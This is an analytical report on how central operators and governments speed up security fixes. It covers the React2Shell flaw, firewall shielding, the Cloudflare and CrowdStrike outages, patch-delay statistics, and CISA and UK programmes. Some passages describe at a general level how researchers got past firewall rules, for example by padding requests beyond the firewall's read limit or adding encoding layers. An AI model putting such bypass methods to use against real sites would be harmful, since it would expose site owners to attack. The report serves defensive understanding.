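A wrong fix can be worse than none, because it shows attackers where the flaw is while users believe they are safe. People write wrong fixes too, and reviewers don't always spot them. But the incomplete fixes that Li and Paxson counted had passed the projects' normal review, whereas the wrong patches in the OSS-CRS review had passed only automated checks. That is a good reason to have a skilled person check a model's patches before they reach the maintainer.

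Central teams can afford to provide that person, and they should also take on the extra work when the AI is wrong. Google already provides such a person in its CodeMender trial, and Stöckli said GitHub Security Lab aims to handle the extra work from false positives itself. Maintainers still have to judge each patch, since they know the program's users and will have to support the code for years.

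## React2Shell: shielding websites from the network while owners patch

A central team can write a fix for everyone, but each website owner still has to install it. In the meantime, companies that carry traffic to many websites can block attacks before they reach the owners' servers. Several did this in December 2025 for React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), a flaw in React, a JavaScript library for building websites.

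### The flaw

Newer versions of React let a page in a visitor's browser call a function on the website's server. The browser sends the function's inputs as structured data, which React on the server turns back into objects. React did not properly check what the data referred to, so an attacker could point it to JavaScript's own internal functions, including one that turns text into runnable code, and make the server run any code they supplied.

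An attacker could exploit React2Shell with a single web request and no password. React (2025) gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and warned that a site could be vulnerable even if its developers had never written a function for browsers to call. The flaw also affected Next.js, a widely used framework that Vercel builds on React.

Lachlan Davidson found the flaw after well over a hundred hours of work. His research partner Sylvie, who tells the story on sylvie.fyi, then scanned four million domains and found that about 2% ran some version of Next.js. Only version 15 and later had the flaw, so some sites were safe because their owners had not upgraded.

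### Four days of preparation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2025 | Davidson reports the flaw to Meta, which created React |
| 30 November | Meta's researchers confirm it |
| 1 December | The React team writes a fix and starts working with hosting companies |
| 2 December, 17:00 UTC | Cloudflare switches on a rule that blocks the attack |
| 3 December, about 15:00 UTC | React publishes the fix and announces the flaw |
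| 4 December, 21:30 UTC | The security firm Rapid7 confirms that a working exploit is public |
| 5 December | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities |

The React team released a fix in four days, compared with the Zero Day Initiative's median of about 100. During those days Vercel alerted Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and other companies that host websites or carry their traffic. According to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, every major platform had some protection by the time of the announcement. Cloudflare (2025) reported no attempts to use the flaw in the roughly 22 hours between adding its protective rule and the announcement, so the flaw seems to have stayed secret until then.

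This worked partly because Vercel's technology chief, Talha Tariq, had personal relationships with security leaders at the large companies. In CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, he says he relied on those relationships and that the industry needs a more lasting arrangement. A small hosting company without such contacts probably heard about the flaw at the same time as the attackers.

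Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within hours. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, linked some of the first attempts to Chinese groups. Some of these attempts may have failed, because no working exploit was public yet and a fake one was circulating. Sylvie writes that several reputable sites reported the fake exploit as real, and that some scanning tools wrongly told owners their sites were safe. Owners who relied on those tools would have had a reason not to patch.

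The real exploit became public about 30 hours after the announcement. Sylvie thinks it would have taken longer if Amazon had not published its blocking rules, because people working on the exploit said the rules had given them a big clue. A published rule can help attackers in much the same way as a published fix, because it describes what an attack looks like. Cloudflare's announcement gave only the rules' identification numbers.

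### How a web application firewall works

A web application firewall filters requests to a website. The site's owner directs visitors to the firewall operator's servers, which hold each request in memory, compare it with a list of rules, and then block it or pass it on to the site. A rule against React2Shell might look for the text an attacker needs to reach JavaScript's code-running function. The firewall can't run the request to see what it does, so it can only check what the request contains.

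The main advantage is speed. Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites, and a new setting reaches 90% of its servers within seconds. It gave the React2Shell rule to both free and paying customers and set it to block by default. A shop whose owner had not logged in for two years was therefore protected a day before the flaw became public, as long as its traffic went through Cloudflare's firewall. The rules were on automatically for free customers, but Cloudflare told paying customers to check that theirs were enabled.

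A rule written for one flaw can also help against others that nobody has found yet. In May 2026, after React and Vercel announced another group of vulnerabilities, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that rules written for two earlier flaws already covered some of the new ones. Cloudflare was still studying whether it could block others.

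A firewall protects only sites whose traffic passes through it, and it leaves the flaw on the server. An attacker who finds the server's own address may be able to bypass the firewall. Owners behind a firewall may also feel less urgency about patching, although React, Cloudflare and Vercel all told them to update at once. Cloudflare's threat team repeated this advice in its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. In June 2026, however, Cloudflare said that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than the speed of the patch. Cloudflare sells that architecture, and the evidence from React2Shell supports the claim only for sites behind a firewall that attackers can't get past.

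### Getting past the rules

Sylvie got past Cloudflare's firewall on the day of the announcement. The firewall read only the first part of a long request. Its limit was 128 kilobytes for free customers and higher for some large companies' sites, but always below the one megabyte that Next.js accepted. Sylvie added junk data to push the text that would have revealed the attack beyond the part that the firewall read. Davidson passed the finding to Cloudflare that night.

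Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way past its firewall, and within about a week 116 researchers had sent 156 reports. Vercel accepted 38 as valid and paid $1 million for 20 distinct techniques. Sylvie counts 23, five of them from the pair who discovered the flaw. Some researchers hid the text the firewall searched for under one more layer of encoding than the firewall would undo. Others made the server assemble that text from harmless pieces.

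For each report, Vercel reproduced the technique, turned it into an automatic test, added a firewall rule and released it worldwide. It did this 20 times in the first 48 hours and cut its average response from two hours to 30 minutes, with AI models helping to reproduce the reports. It also shared the techniques with other operators. This is a good argument for concentration, because a single website owner could hardly have paid for that search or repeated it every half hour. But 20 successful bypasses in about a week also show that the first rules had many gaps, which attackers could have found without reporting them.

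Vercel therefore added a second barrier inside the servers it runs. It blocks the code-running function itself while React handles a request, so disguising the text doesn't help an attacker. The barrier covers 96% of Vercel's traffic. Cloudflare's own hosting service, Workers, never allowed that function, so vulnerable sites there were safe from the start. A company that only passes traffic along can't add such a barrier, because it doesn't control the server.

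The second barrier also records any attack that gets past the first. These records are better evidence than a count of blocked requests, and Vercel says they show that the firewall was highly effective. But Vercel doesn't say how many attacks got through, and the records can't cover the time before the barrier existed. On 4 December Sylvie found by accident that the exploit worked on a site hosted by Vercel once it was past the firewall, although Vercel's staff had said the platform had further protection. Vercel's early public assurances were therefore too strong.

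### Blocked requests and break-ins

Cloudflare's two main rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, with 12.7 million in the busiest hour. This is a poor measure of attacks prevented, because several of the most common senders identified themselves as security scanners and most of the sites they tested probably didn't have the flaw. Vercel's count of six million attempts is more informative because it covers only sites running vulnerable versions of Next.js.

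The number of servers still vulnerable is hard to establish too. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, first found 77,664 vulnerable addresses, and CyberInsider reported that the number had fallen to 28,964 by 7 December. A day later, according to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*, Shadowserver counted more than 165,000. Servers don't become vulnerable that quickly, so the increase most likely came from a more thorough scan.

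By 31 December the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to about 90,300, including 68,400 in the United States, according to Briefly's *RondoDox Botnet Exploits Critical React2Shell Flaw to Hijack IoT Devices*. If the two later scans are comparable, 55% of the servers found vulnerable in the first were still vulnerable 23 days later. That would mean a half-life close to the 27 days that Lbath and colleagues cite for silent updates, and nearly three million machine-days of exposure between the two scans.

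Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that a scanner may flag a site as vulnerable even if it has protection inside the server. A firewall that blocks the scanner's test request can also make a vulnerable server look safe. So we can't tell from the totals how many of those servers attackers could have broken into.

*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from JPCERT/CC, Japan's national coordination centre for computer emergencies, describes what happened to one unprotected server. Intruders installed software that mines cryptocurrency on the afternoon of 5 December, Japanese time, about nine hours after Rapid7 had confirmed the public exploit. Others added several hidden ways back in. More than 100 addresses sent suspicious requests over three days. On 7 December somebody replaced the site's contents with a notice in four languages telling the owner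 to patch. The owner learned of the break-ins only when a user reported the notice, 54 hours after the first one.

By the middle of the month, Palo Alto Networks' response team had counted more than 60 affected organisations, and Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) reported several hundred compromised machines. CyberScoop's *React2Shell fallout spreads to sensitive targets as public exploits hit all-time high* reports that in one case, on 5 December, attackers started ransomware within a minute of getting in. Several hundred is well under 1% of 165,000, but Microsoft could see only some of the victims, and many break-ins go unnoticed for longer than two weeks.

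The attacks continued long after the first month. GreyNoise's *React2Shell Update* (2026) reports 8.1 million attack sessions on the company's sensors by 7 January, with 300,000 to 400,000 more still arriving each day. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* describes an automated operation that broke into 766 machines within 24 hours, about four months after the fix came out. The attackers took database passwords from over 90% of them.

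A single campaign in November 2026 did far more damage. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* reports that attackers using AI stole more than 50,000 passwords and access keys from over 19,000 victims. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, counts these victims as more than 400 organisations. According to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026), the attackers checked public lists of newly issued website certificates every three minutes, so they could test a new server within minutes of it going online. Some victims may therefore have been new servers set up with old code, which counts from December 2025 would not include. The attackers also left a login key that kept working after the owner patched.

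None of these accounts separates victims behind a firewall from the rest, so nobody can calculate how much shielding cut the rate of break-ins. The indirect evidence is favourable: Vercel's second barrier would have revealed large numbers of successful bypasses, and Sylvie and Davidson had to spend hours getting past filters, while sites without them were broken into immediately. Shielding clearly protected many owners in the first days. Judging from how the attacks worked, the remaining victims a year later were mostly owners who had never been shielded or had not used the time to patch.

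Owners who had updated promptly had to update again. On 11 December React (2025) announced two further flaws, which researchers had found while testing the first fix. Neither could give an attacker control of the server, but one could freeze it and the other could reveal its source code. The first repair for the freezing flaw was also incomplete. Cloudflare could add rules for the new flaws centrally, while each owner had to test and install the fixes themselves.

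### The outage of 5 December

An operator that can quickly protect every site it serves can also break them just as quickly. On 5 December Cloudflare was raising its 128-kilobyte reading limit to one megabyte. It did not name Sylvie's report as the reason, but the change closed the gap the report described. Cloudflare (2025) explains what went wrong in a detailed account published the same day.

Cloudflare released the new limit gradually, as it does with software. During the release, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle longer requests. Customers didn't need the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a separate system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. The tool used a rule that ran a further set of test rules. Cloudflare had often used its emergency switch on faulty rules, but never on one of this type. The older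 version of its software correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the rule's results, which didn't exist. Every request to the affected sites then failed with an error code, and visitors saw blank pages.

The failure began at 08:47 UTC and lasted about 25 minutes. It affected customers who used Cloudflare's older software with the standard firewall rules switched on, and who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. (Cloudflare later described the 28% as a share of applications, which is a different measure because a few large sites can carry much of the traffic.) The bug had gone unnoticed for years, and the newer version of the software, written in a stricter programming language, didn't have it.

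For a site with the React flaw, 25 minutes offline was much less harmful than 54 hours with intruders on the server. But many of the affected sites didn't use React, so they didn't need the longer reading limit. They went offline only because they shared a firewall with sites that did. Seventeen days earlier, on 18 November, a faulty data file for spotting automated visitors had disrupted Cloudflare's network for over two hours. Customers could not easily leave Cloudflare during that failure, because the login page for its control panel depended on a Cloudflare service that was down.

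### CrowdStrike and dependence on one supplier

A similar mistake had done much more damage the year before. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks but can also crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a new file of detection rules. One rule used a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so it read invalid memory and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million machines had crashed. They were under 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

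Both companies treated a change in data or settings as safer than a change in software, and sent it to everyone at once. Cloudflare could undo its mistake on its own servers, so customers' sites came back without customers having to do anything. CrowdStrike's error made customers' machines crash each time they started. Many couldn't receive the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one by one, and some airlines needed days to recover. A central operator is therefore less risky when it works on its own equipment than when it can disable its customers' equipment.

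In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists warned about this kind of dependence in a report on Microsoft's dominance. They compared the world's computers to a field planted with a single crop. When almost every machine runs the same system, an attack that works on one works on nearly all, and each infected machine can help infect others. They also argued that Microsoft's tightly connected products were too complex to secure and made it hard for customers to leave. One of their remedies was to keep any operating system below half of the machines in government and in each critical industry.

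They were concerned about attackers, whereas Cloudflare and CrowdStrike caused their own failures. The reasoning still applies because customers of one supplier fail together in either case. React2Shell illustrates their original argument, since one flaw in a shared library exposed sites worldwide to attack. Variety did help, because sites on older versions of Next.js or on other frameworks were safe.

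The usual reply is that many small operators would fail more often, but at different times. Suppose 1,000 websites each run their own protection, and each goes down for an hour a month at a random time. Each site would lose 720 minutes a year. A site affected by both of Cloudflare's failures lost about 155 minutes, less than a quarter as much. But ten or more of the independent sites would be down together for only about one minute a year, whereas one failure at a shared operator can take down all 1,000 at once.

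A failure shared by many sites can be worse than separate failures, depending on whether users can switch to another site. If a customer can buy the same goods from another shop, separate failures are almost harmless, while a shared failure stops all sales. If each site serves only its own users, as a town council's does, the harm is closer to the total of lost minutes, and the large operator is the better choice. Small operators would also have done worse against React2Shell, because few of them would have heard about it before the announcement or kept up with 20 rule changes in two days.

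A middle course is to have several large operators share information but run separate systems. This is roughly what happened in December 2025. Vercel passed its bypass techniques to competitors, and Cloudflare's outage did not stop Amazon's or Vercel's firewalls. This arrangement protects the internet as a whole better than it protects any one customer, because most sites use a single operator and can't switch to another within 25 minutes.

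### What the operators have changed since

After the outage, Cloudflare put its repair plan ahead of other work and stopped all other changes to its network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks later, identifies the ability to change settings worldwide within seconds as the common cause of both failures. The company completed the work by 1 May 2026, according to its *Code Orange* progress report. It now releases most settings changes in stages, watches for errors and automatically reverses a change if they appear. In some systems, free customers get each change first.

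Cloudflare also changed how it handles failures that still happen. Its software now keeps the last working settings if it can. If it can't, each part either stops traffic or lets it through, as engineers decided beforehand. Staff have emergency access to 18 key services even when the network is down, and more than 200 people practised using it in April. AI reviewers check every code change against written rules, including one that would have caught the December mistake.

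CrowdStrike made similar changes after 2024, releasing detection files in stages and letting customers choose how early to receive them. Microsoft has been working on ways for security programs to run outside the core of Windows, so that a crash in one of them would not take down the computer.

These changes can make sites less secure. If a firewall fails and lets traffic through, the site stays online, but a server with the React flaw is open to attack until somebody restores the filter. Owners who have patched their sites can accept that risk, but those who haven't may be better off letting their sites go offline. Cloudflare has said that customers of some services will probably be able to choose between the two, which makes sense because Cloudflare can't always tell which sites have the flaw.

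Staged releases also take longer. The delay would have mattered little for the first React2Shell rule, since Cloudflare had 22 hours to spare, but it would matter a great deal for a flaw that attackers found first, or for a new bypass during an attack like the one in December, when the rules matched millions of requests an hour. Vercel's 20 updates in 48 hours were valuable because they went out worldwide soon after each report, on average within two hours at first and later within 30 minutes. An operator can reduce the delay by testing a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, but the operator still has to decide how long to watch before switching the rule on for everyone.

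## Government lists and scanning services: how long organisations take to install fixes

Blocking an attack in the network helps most if the system's owner then installs the fix. Many owners take weeks, and measurements suggest they are getting slower. To speed them up, the United States publishes a list of flaws that attackers are already using and gives its own agencies deadlines for fixing them. The United Kingdom scans the systems of public bodies and tells each one what to fix. In both countries a central team finds the flaws, but thousands of separate owners still have to install the fixes.

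### How long owners take

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes the most widely quoted figure on patching time in its yearly report on data breaches. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the 2026 edition studied how about 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on the US list, which are among the most urgent to fix. The median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Exploiting vulnerabilities became the most common way into a network for the first time in the report's 19 years, overtaking stolen passwords.

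Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning, supplied more than a billion repair records for the report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only nine days from detection to repair, the same as before. This median is lower than Verizon's 43 days probably because it measures the time to fix one copy of a flaw on one machine, while Verizon's appears to run until an organisation has fixed every copy. A company that repairs half of its 100 affected laptops within nine days and the last one on day 43 would fit both figures. The nine-day median may also leave out copies that nobody has fixed yet, which would make repairs look faster than they are.

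Qualys also tracked how many copies of a flaw remained unfixed after the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list. In 2025, 35% were still open 28 days later, up from 27% in 2024. Owners closed more copies by day 28 than the year before, about 343 million compared with about 216 million, but the total grew faster, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Some of that growth may be only because Qualys scanned more machines.

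Owners had fixed 12% of the copies before CISA listed the flaw. On day 28 after the listing, 35% were still open, which implies a half-life of about 21 days. At that pace, fewer than 2% would have been open after four months. Qualys instead found a long tail of about 9%, or 47 million copies, that showed no sign of being fixed. The exponential curve used earlier for exposure therefore understates how long the slowest machines take.

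Verizon suggested that there may be a limit to how fast people can patch when they have to check, schedule and approve each change. Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap, and Qualys sells tools for that. The nine-day median has not improved, which supports the idea of a limit, but the records don't show whether automated patching would do better. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and new CVEs have more than doubled since then, so current delays are probably longer.

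### When the first attack comes

The most recent data on attackers comes from VulnCheck. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication of the CVE to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But attackers had used 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. Garrity measures from publication because, as he explains in *State of Exploitation 2026*, defenders often learn of a flaw then.

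Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated a far more alarming mean time to exploit of minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), so the average attack came a week before the fix. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, in which attackers got in through exploits in 32% of intrusions, so its clients are victims of fairly capable attackers. A mean is also sensitive to a few extreme cases. If attackers used one flaw 97 days before its fix and nine others three days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven days, although nine of the ten owners had three days to act.

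Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses a different measure, the time until a flaw enters CISA's list. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025. VulnCheck's median is much longer, probably because it includes many flaws that attackers began exploiting only months or years after publication.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, in Help Net Security | Detection of a listed flaw | Organisation has patched it completely | Median 43 days |
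| Qualys, in Abbasi | Detection of a listed flaw | One copy fixed | Median 9 days |
| VulnCheck, in Garrity | CVE published | First evidence of attacks | Median 80 days |
| Mandiant, in Positive Technologies | Fix released | First attack | Mean minus 7 days |
| Rapid7 | CVE published | CISA lists the flaw | Median 5 days |

VulnCheck's counts are a safer guide than the difference between two rows of the table. About 200 of the 495 flaws it counted in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days of publication, so an owner who needs 43 days to install a fix would have been too late for at least 40% of them. No patching speed would have been enough for the 23% that attackers used on or before the day of publication. Qualys found something similar in a smaller sample. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that owners fixed 88% of 52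 weaponised flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them, and that about half of those flaws had a working attack before a patch existed.

Garrity's figures are also the best evidence that AI has not yet caused a surge in newly exploited flaws. The number of flaws attacked within a month has barely changed since 2024, although the number of CVEs grew by 45% in half a year. Of the 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI, 14 (1.3%) were attacked, about the same share as for all flaws. These figures may rise, because evidence of attacks often appears long after publication.

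### Why private disclosure protects less

Language models can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, as the Firefox experiments showed. In November, Google reported that attackers were using language models and agent software to reverse-engineer security patches (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). How soon an attack follows a fix therefore depends less on the attacker's skill than it used to.

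An open-source project also finds it hard to keep a flaw completely secret until the fix comes out, because someone has to discuss the problem, change the code and test the change. In the picture decoder example, a developer might add a test file with an enormous width a week before the release. Few people would have noticed this in the past, but an agent can watch every change to thousands of projects, check whether each one hides a security fix, and try to build an exploit. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports this argument from Anil Madhavapeddy, who wants projects to patch and release faster.

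The PHP flaws of October 2026, which researchers named PHP2Shell, show that details of a privately reported flaw can leak before a fix is announced. PHP runs on some 70% of websites. Security researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how a team at the security startup Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits this year and told the PHP Foundation privately. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that details then leaked before the planned announcement. PHP released its fixes on 21 October.

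*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, before the patches were released, and mass activity began shortly after the release. Nobody has shown how the earliest attackers learned of the flaws. They could have had the leaked details or found the bugs themselves, and PHP2Shell appears to be the flaw that Lbath and colleagues say three parties reported to the maintainers within six weeks. A shorter period of secrecy would have helped in either case.

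The private period still did some good. Whittaker judges that defenders largely averted mass hacking of websites. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that CISA and researchers had confirmed some successful attacks by 27 October, though earlier warnings had been slow to come true. The number of victims remained unclear.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how many owners spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the repaired package and how to tell that it had arrived. PHP published fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5. Arghire notes that many servers run older versions. Their owners face an upgrade that could break the website. A language model won't shorten the resulting delay much unless somebody trusts it to change and test the site.

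### Fixes that never reach a release

An owner can also install every update promptly and still have the flaw. Open-source projects usually keep a main copy of the code, where developers work on the next version, and separate copies for the versions people are running. A developer who fixes a flaw in the main copy also has to add the fix to each supported version. If nobody does this, the newest release still contains the flaw, and attackers can use the public record of changes to find it.

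Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls these cases backport gaps. He says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The most serious cases were easy to find because the note attached to the change often cited the project's own security advisory. Backporting is largely manual, since only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects had automated it but forgot to apply the label that starts the process, or the automation did not work. Small teams tended to spend their time on new features.

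Nisimi now scans for such gaps automatically and has found thousands. Some may turn out to be harmless, but he reports serious vulnerabilities in popular projects. Attackers can run the same search. A central scan suits this problem well, because one person can check every project and a single backport repairs the release for all its users. The scan doesn't need a Mythos-class model, because the maintainers have already found the flaw and written the fix.

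Patch delay does not capture machines that are still vulnerable on the newest version, because their owners appear to have no delay. Exposure includes these machines, provided somebody notices that they are vulnerable.

### The US list and its deadlines

CISA created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in 2021. A "binding operational directive" required civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, usually 14 to 21 days after listing, according to the Taiwanese report *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026). Agencies had to report their progress, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, missing a date carried no penalty.

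On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced this order and an older one with a new directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026). One reason it gives is that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. An agency now answers four questions about each flaw: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, so the agency only has to answer the first itself.

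Depending on the answers, an agency has three, 14 or 60 days to fix the flaw, or can wait until the next major upgrade. The three-day limit, which includes weekends, applies when outsiders can reach the system, attackers are already using the flaw, and they can either automate the attack or take total control. The agency may also meet this limit by taking the system off the internet. The least dangerous flaws can wait longer than before, which makes sense when owners can't fix everything.

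For the worst flaws, agencies must also check whether somebody has already broken in. According to VulnCheck's figures, attackers use a quarter of exploited flaws by the day of publication, so a patch on day three comes too late for those. Installing the patch doesn't remove an intruder either, as the React2Keys campaign showed. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA advises agencies to decide within two hours whether a new entry needs this treatment, apply critical patches within 24 hours and finish a report on any intrusion within 72 hours.

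The deadline is counted from the day CISA lists a flaw, so part of the delay lies with CISA. If a typical flaw takes five days to reach the list, as Rapid7 found, the strictest deadline falls about eight days after the flaw is published, compared with 19 to 26 days under the old deadlines. In the PHP case, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a deadline of 29 October, which was eight days after the fix and 12 days after the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaws.

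The list is also incomplete. It gained 82 flaws in the first half of 2026, while the intelligence company Flashpoint tracked 239 under attack, according to its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), and VulnCheck counted 495. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws against real vulnerable machines that it runs as bait, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. A company that fixed only the listed flaws would have left most of the attacked ones open. Flashpoint and VulnCheck sell rival lists and may accept weaker evidence, but that would not easily explain the attacks seen on the bait machines.

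The available figures can't show whether CISA's list makes organisations patch faster. Verizon found that organisations fixed a smaller share of listed flaws in 2025 than in 2024, but the directive binds few of those organisations, and the number of flaws had grown. Comparing listed flaws with unlisted ones would overstate the list's effect, because owners hurry to fix a flaw under attack whether or not CISA lists it. A fair test would compare federal agencies with similar organisations outside the government, before and after the new limits.

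Such a test will take time. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply fully. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, its 2028 edition will be the first to cover a year of full compliance. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will make matching rules compulsory on the same date. These rules may matter more than the limits on agencies, since one cloud provider that patches in three days protects all its customers, including many outside the government.

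### The UK's monitoring service

The British government's Vulnerability Monitoring Service scans the internet-facing systems of about 6,000 public bodies for flaws. It tells the owner of each affected system how to fix the flaw and follows up until it is fixed. A small council can therefore learn about weaknesses without employing anyone to look for them.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in February 2026 that the median time to fix serious weaknesses in the domain name system, which directs visitors to the right website, had fallen from about 50 days to eight. For other flaws, it fell from 53 days to 32. The backlog of serious unfixed weaknesses shrank by about three quarters.

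This before-and-after comparison has no control group of public bodies without the service, so other changes could explain some of the improvement. Public bodies had other reasons to take security more seriously in those years. The median could also have fallen because owners fixed the easy cases and left the hard ones open, though the smaller backlog counts against that explanation, at least for the serious weaknesses.

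The gap between the two kinds of flaw is more informative. If public bodies had just become more diligent, both times should have fallen by a similar proportion, but the time to fix domain name flaws fell by 84% and the time to fix other flaws by 40%. An owner can usually correct a domain name record in minutes once somebody points out the mistake, while other flaws often need a supplier's patch, a test and a maintenance window. So the service probably caused much of the drop for flaws that went unfixed mainly because the owner didn't know about them. The department may also have concentrated on domain names, which would produce the same pattern. If it had enrolled public bodies in random order, comparing early with late joiners would have given much better evidence of the service's effect.

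Thirty-two days is still a long time, and it is close to Verizon's median for the previous year, although the two measurements cover different flaws. A central scanner seems to remove the delay before an owner notices a problem, but it seems to do less to shorten the time the owner then takes to install the fix.

### Organisations with little security staff

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most discussion of AI and security focuses on the wrong defenders. Large technology companies can use AI to search their code and will patch the flaws it finds. Other organisations, which the paper calls "trailing-edge", run old software, have few or no security staff and install updates late. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

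Neglecting fixes has been a reasonable gamble for many organisations, because there were more weak targets than skilled attackers to break into them. Attackers pursue a target only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose that an attempt succeeds one time in 20 and takes $1,000 of an expert's time. The attacker needs a prize of more than $20,000, so a small dental practice is safe. If AI does most of the work and an attempt costs $50, any prize above $1,000 is enough, and the practice becomes worth attacking even though its security is no weaker.

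Murphy and Stone add that AI will also let attackers build exploits sooner, so matching today's best defenders will not be enough. They expect laggards to invest only after attacks have done serious damage. Part of that damage falls on customers whose data leaks, and companies rarely have to pay for it, so they have less reason to act in advance.

One good objection is that AI also makes defence cheaper, and a small firm can buy much of its defence from others. A practice that keeps its records with a large cloud provider, uses a browser that updates itself and puts its website behind a shielding network has little left to patch. Murphy and Stone accept that some of the large companies' spending protects their customers, but point out that many firms also run their own software and unusual systems. Another good objection is that attackers also need people to sell stolen data and negotiate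 ransoms, and AI may not save as much time on that work as on breaking in.

A campaign that Amazon's security team described in February 2026 closely fits the cost argument. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical skill, working alone or in a small group, used commercial AI services to plan attacks and write the tools. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which guard the edge of a company's network, in over 55 countries. When a target was well defended, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one.

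The campaign doesn't support the claim about faster exploits, because it used no exploits against the firewalls. The owners had left the login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. Faster patching would not have protected them, but two-factor authentication, which 60% of the surveyed British businesses lacked, probably would have. An outside scanner could also have spotted the open login pages, so a service like the British one would help small firms even if they patched no faster.

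React2Keys is better evidence on patching, since its attackers used AI and a flaw whose fix was almost a year old to reach more than 400 organisations. It also shows a limit in VulnCheck's counts, which track how many flaws attackers use. An automated campaign that uses one old flaw adds nothing to the total, however many organisations it reaches. Attacks on small organisations could therefore have risen steeply even though the number of newly exploited flaws stayed flat. Garrity does report that a third of the flaws newly exploited in early 2026 were in website content management systems, mostly in add-ons for WordPress, which many small organisations use.

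### The outages of November 2026

Patching quickly has drawbacks too. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft's email and office services, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). The aviation failure stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Many people suspected a common cause, because owners everywhere had just been rushing to install the PHP fixes.

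Grantham-Philips and colleagues at the Associated Press found no evidence of one. The government and the companies denied any link or cyberattack. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, months before the PHP alert. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

The NSA's outage is the only one that an official has publicly attributed to emergency patching. The agency said a classified network failed during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the PHP patching. The two accounts are compatible, since agencies often install patches during maintenance.

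*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a broader claim from The Washington Sun. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't match what JPMorgan said in public, and the executives had a motive to blame rushed fixes rather than ordinary mismanagement.

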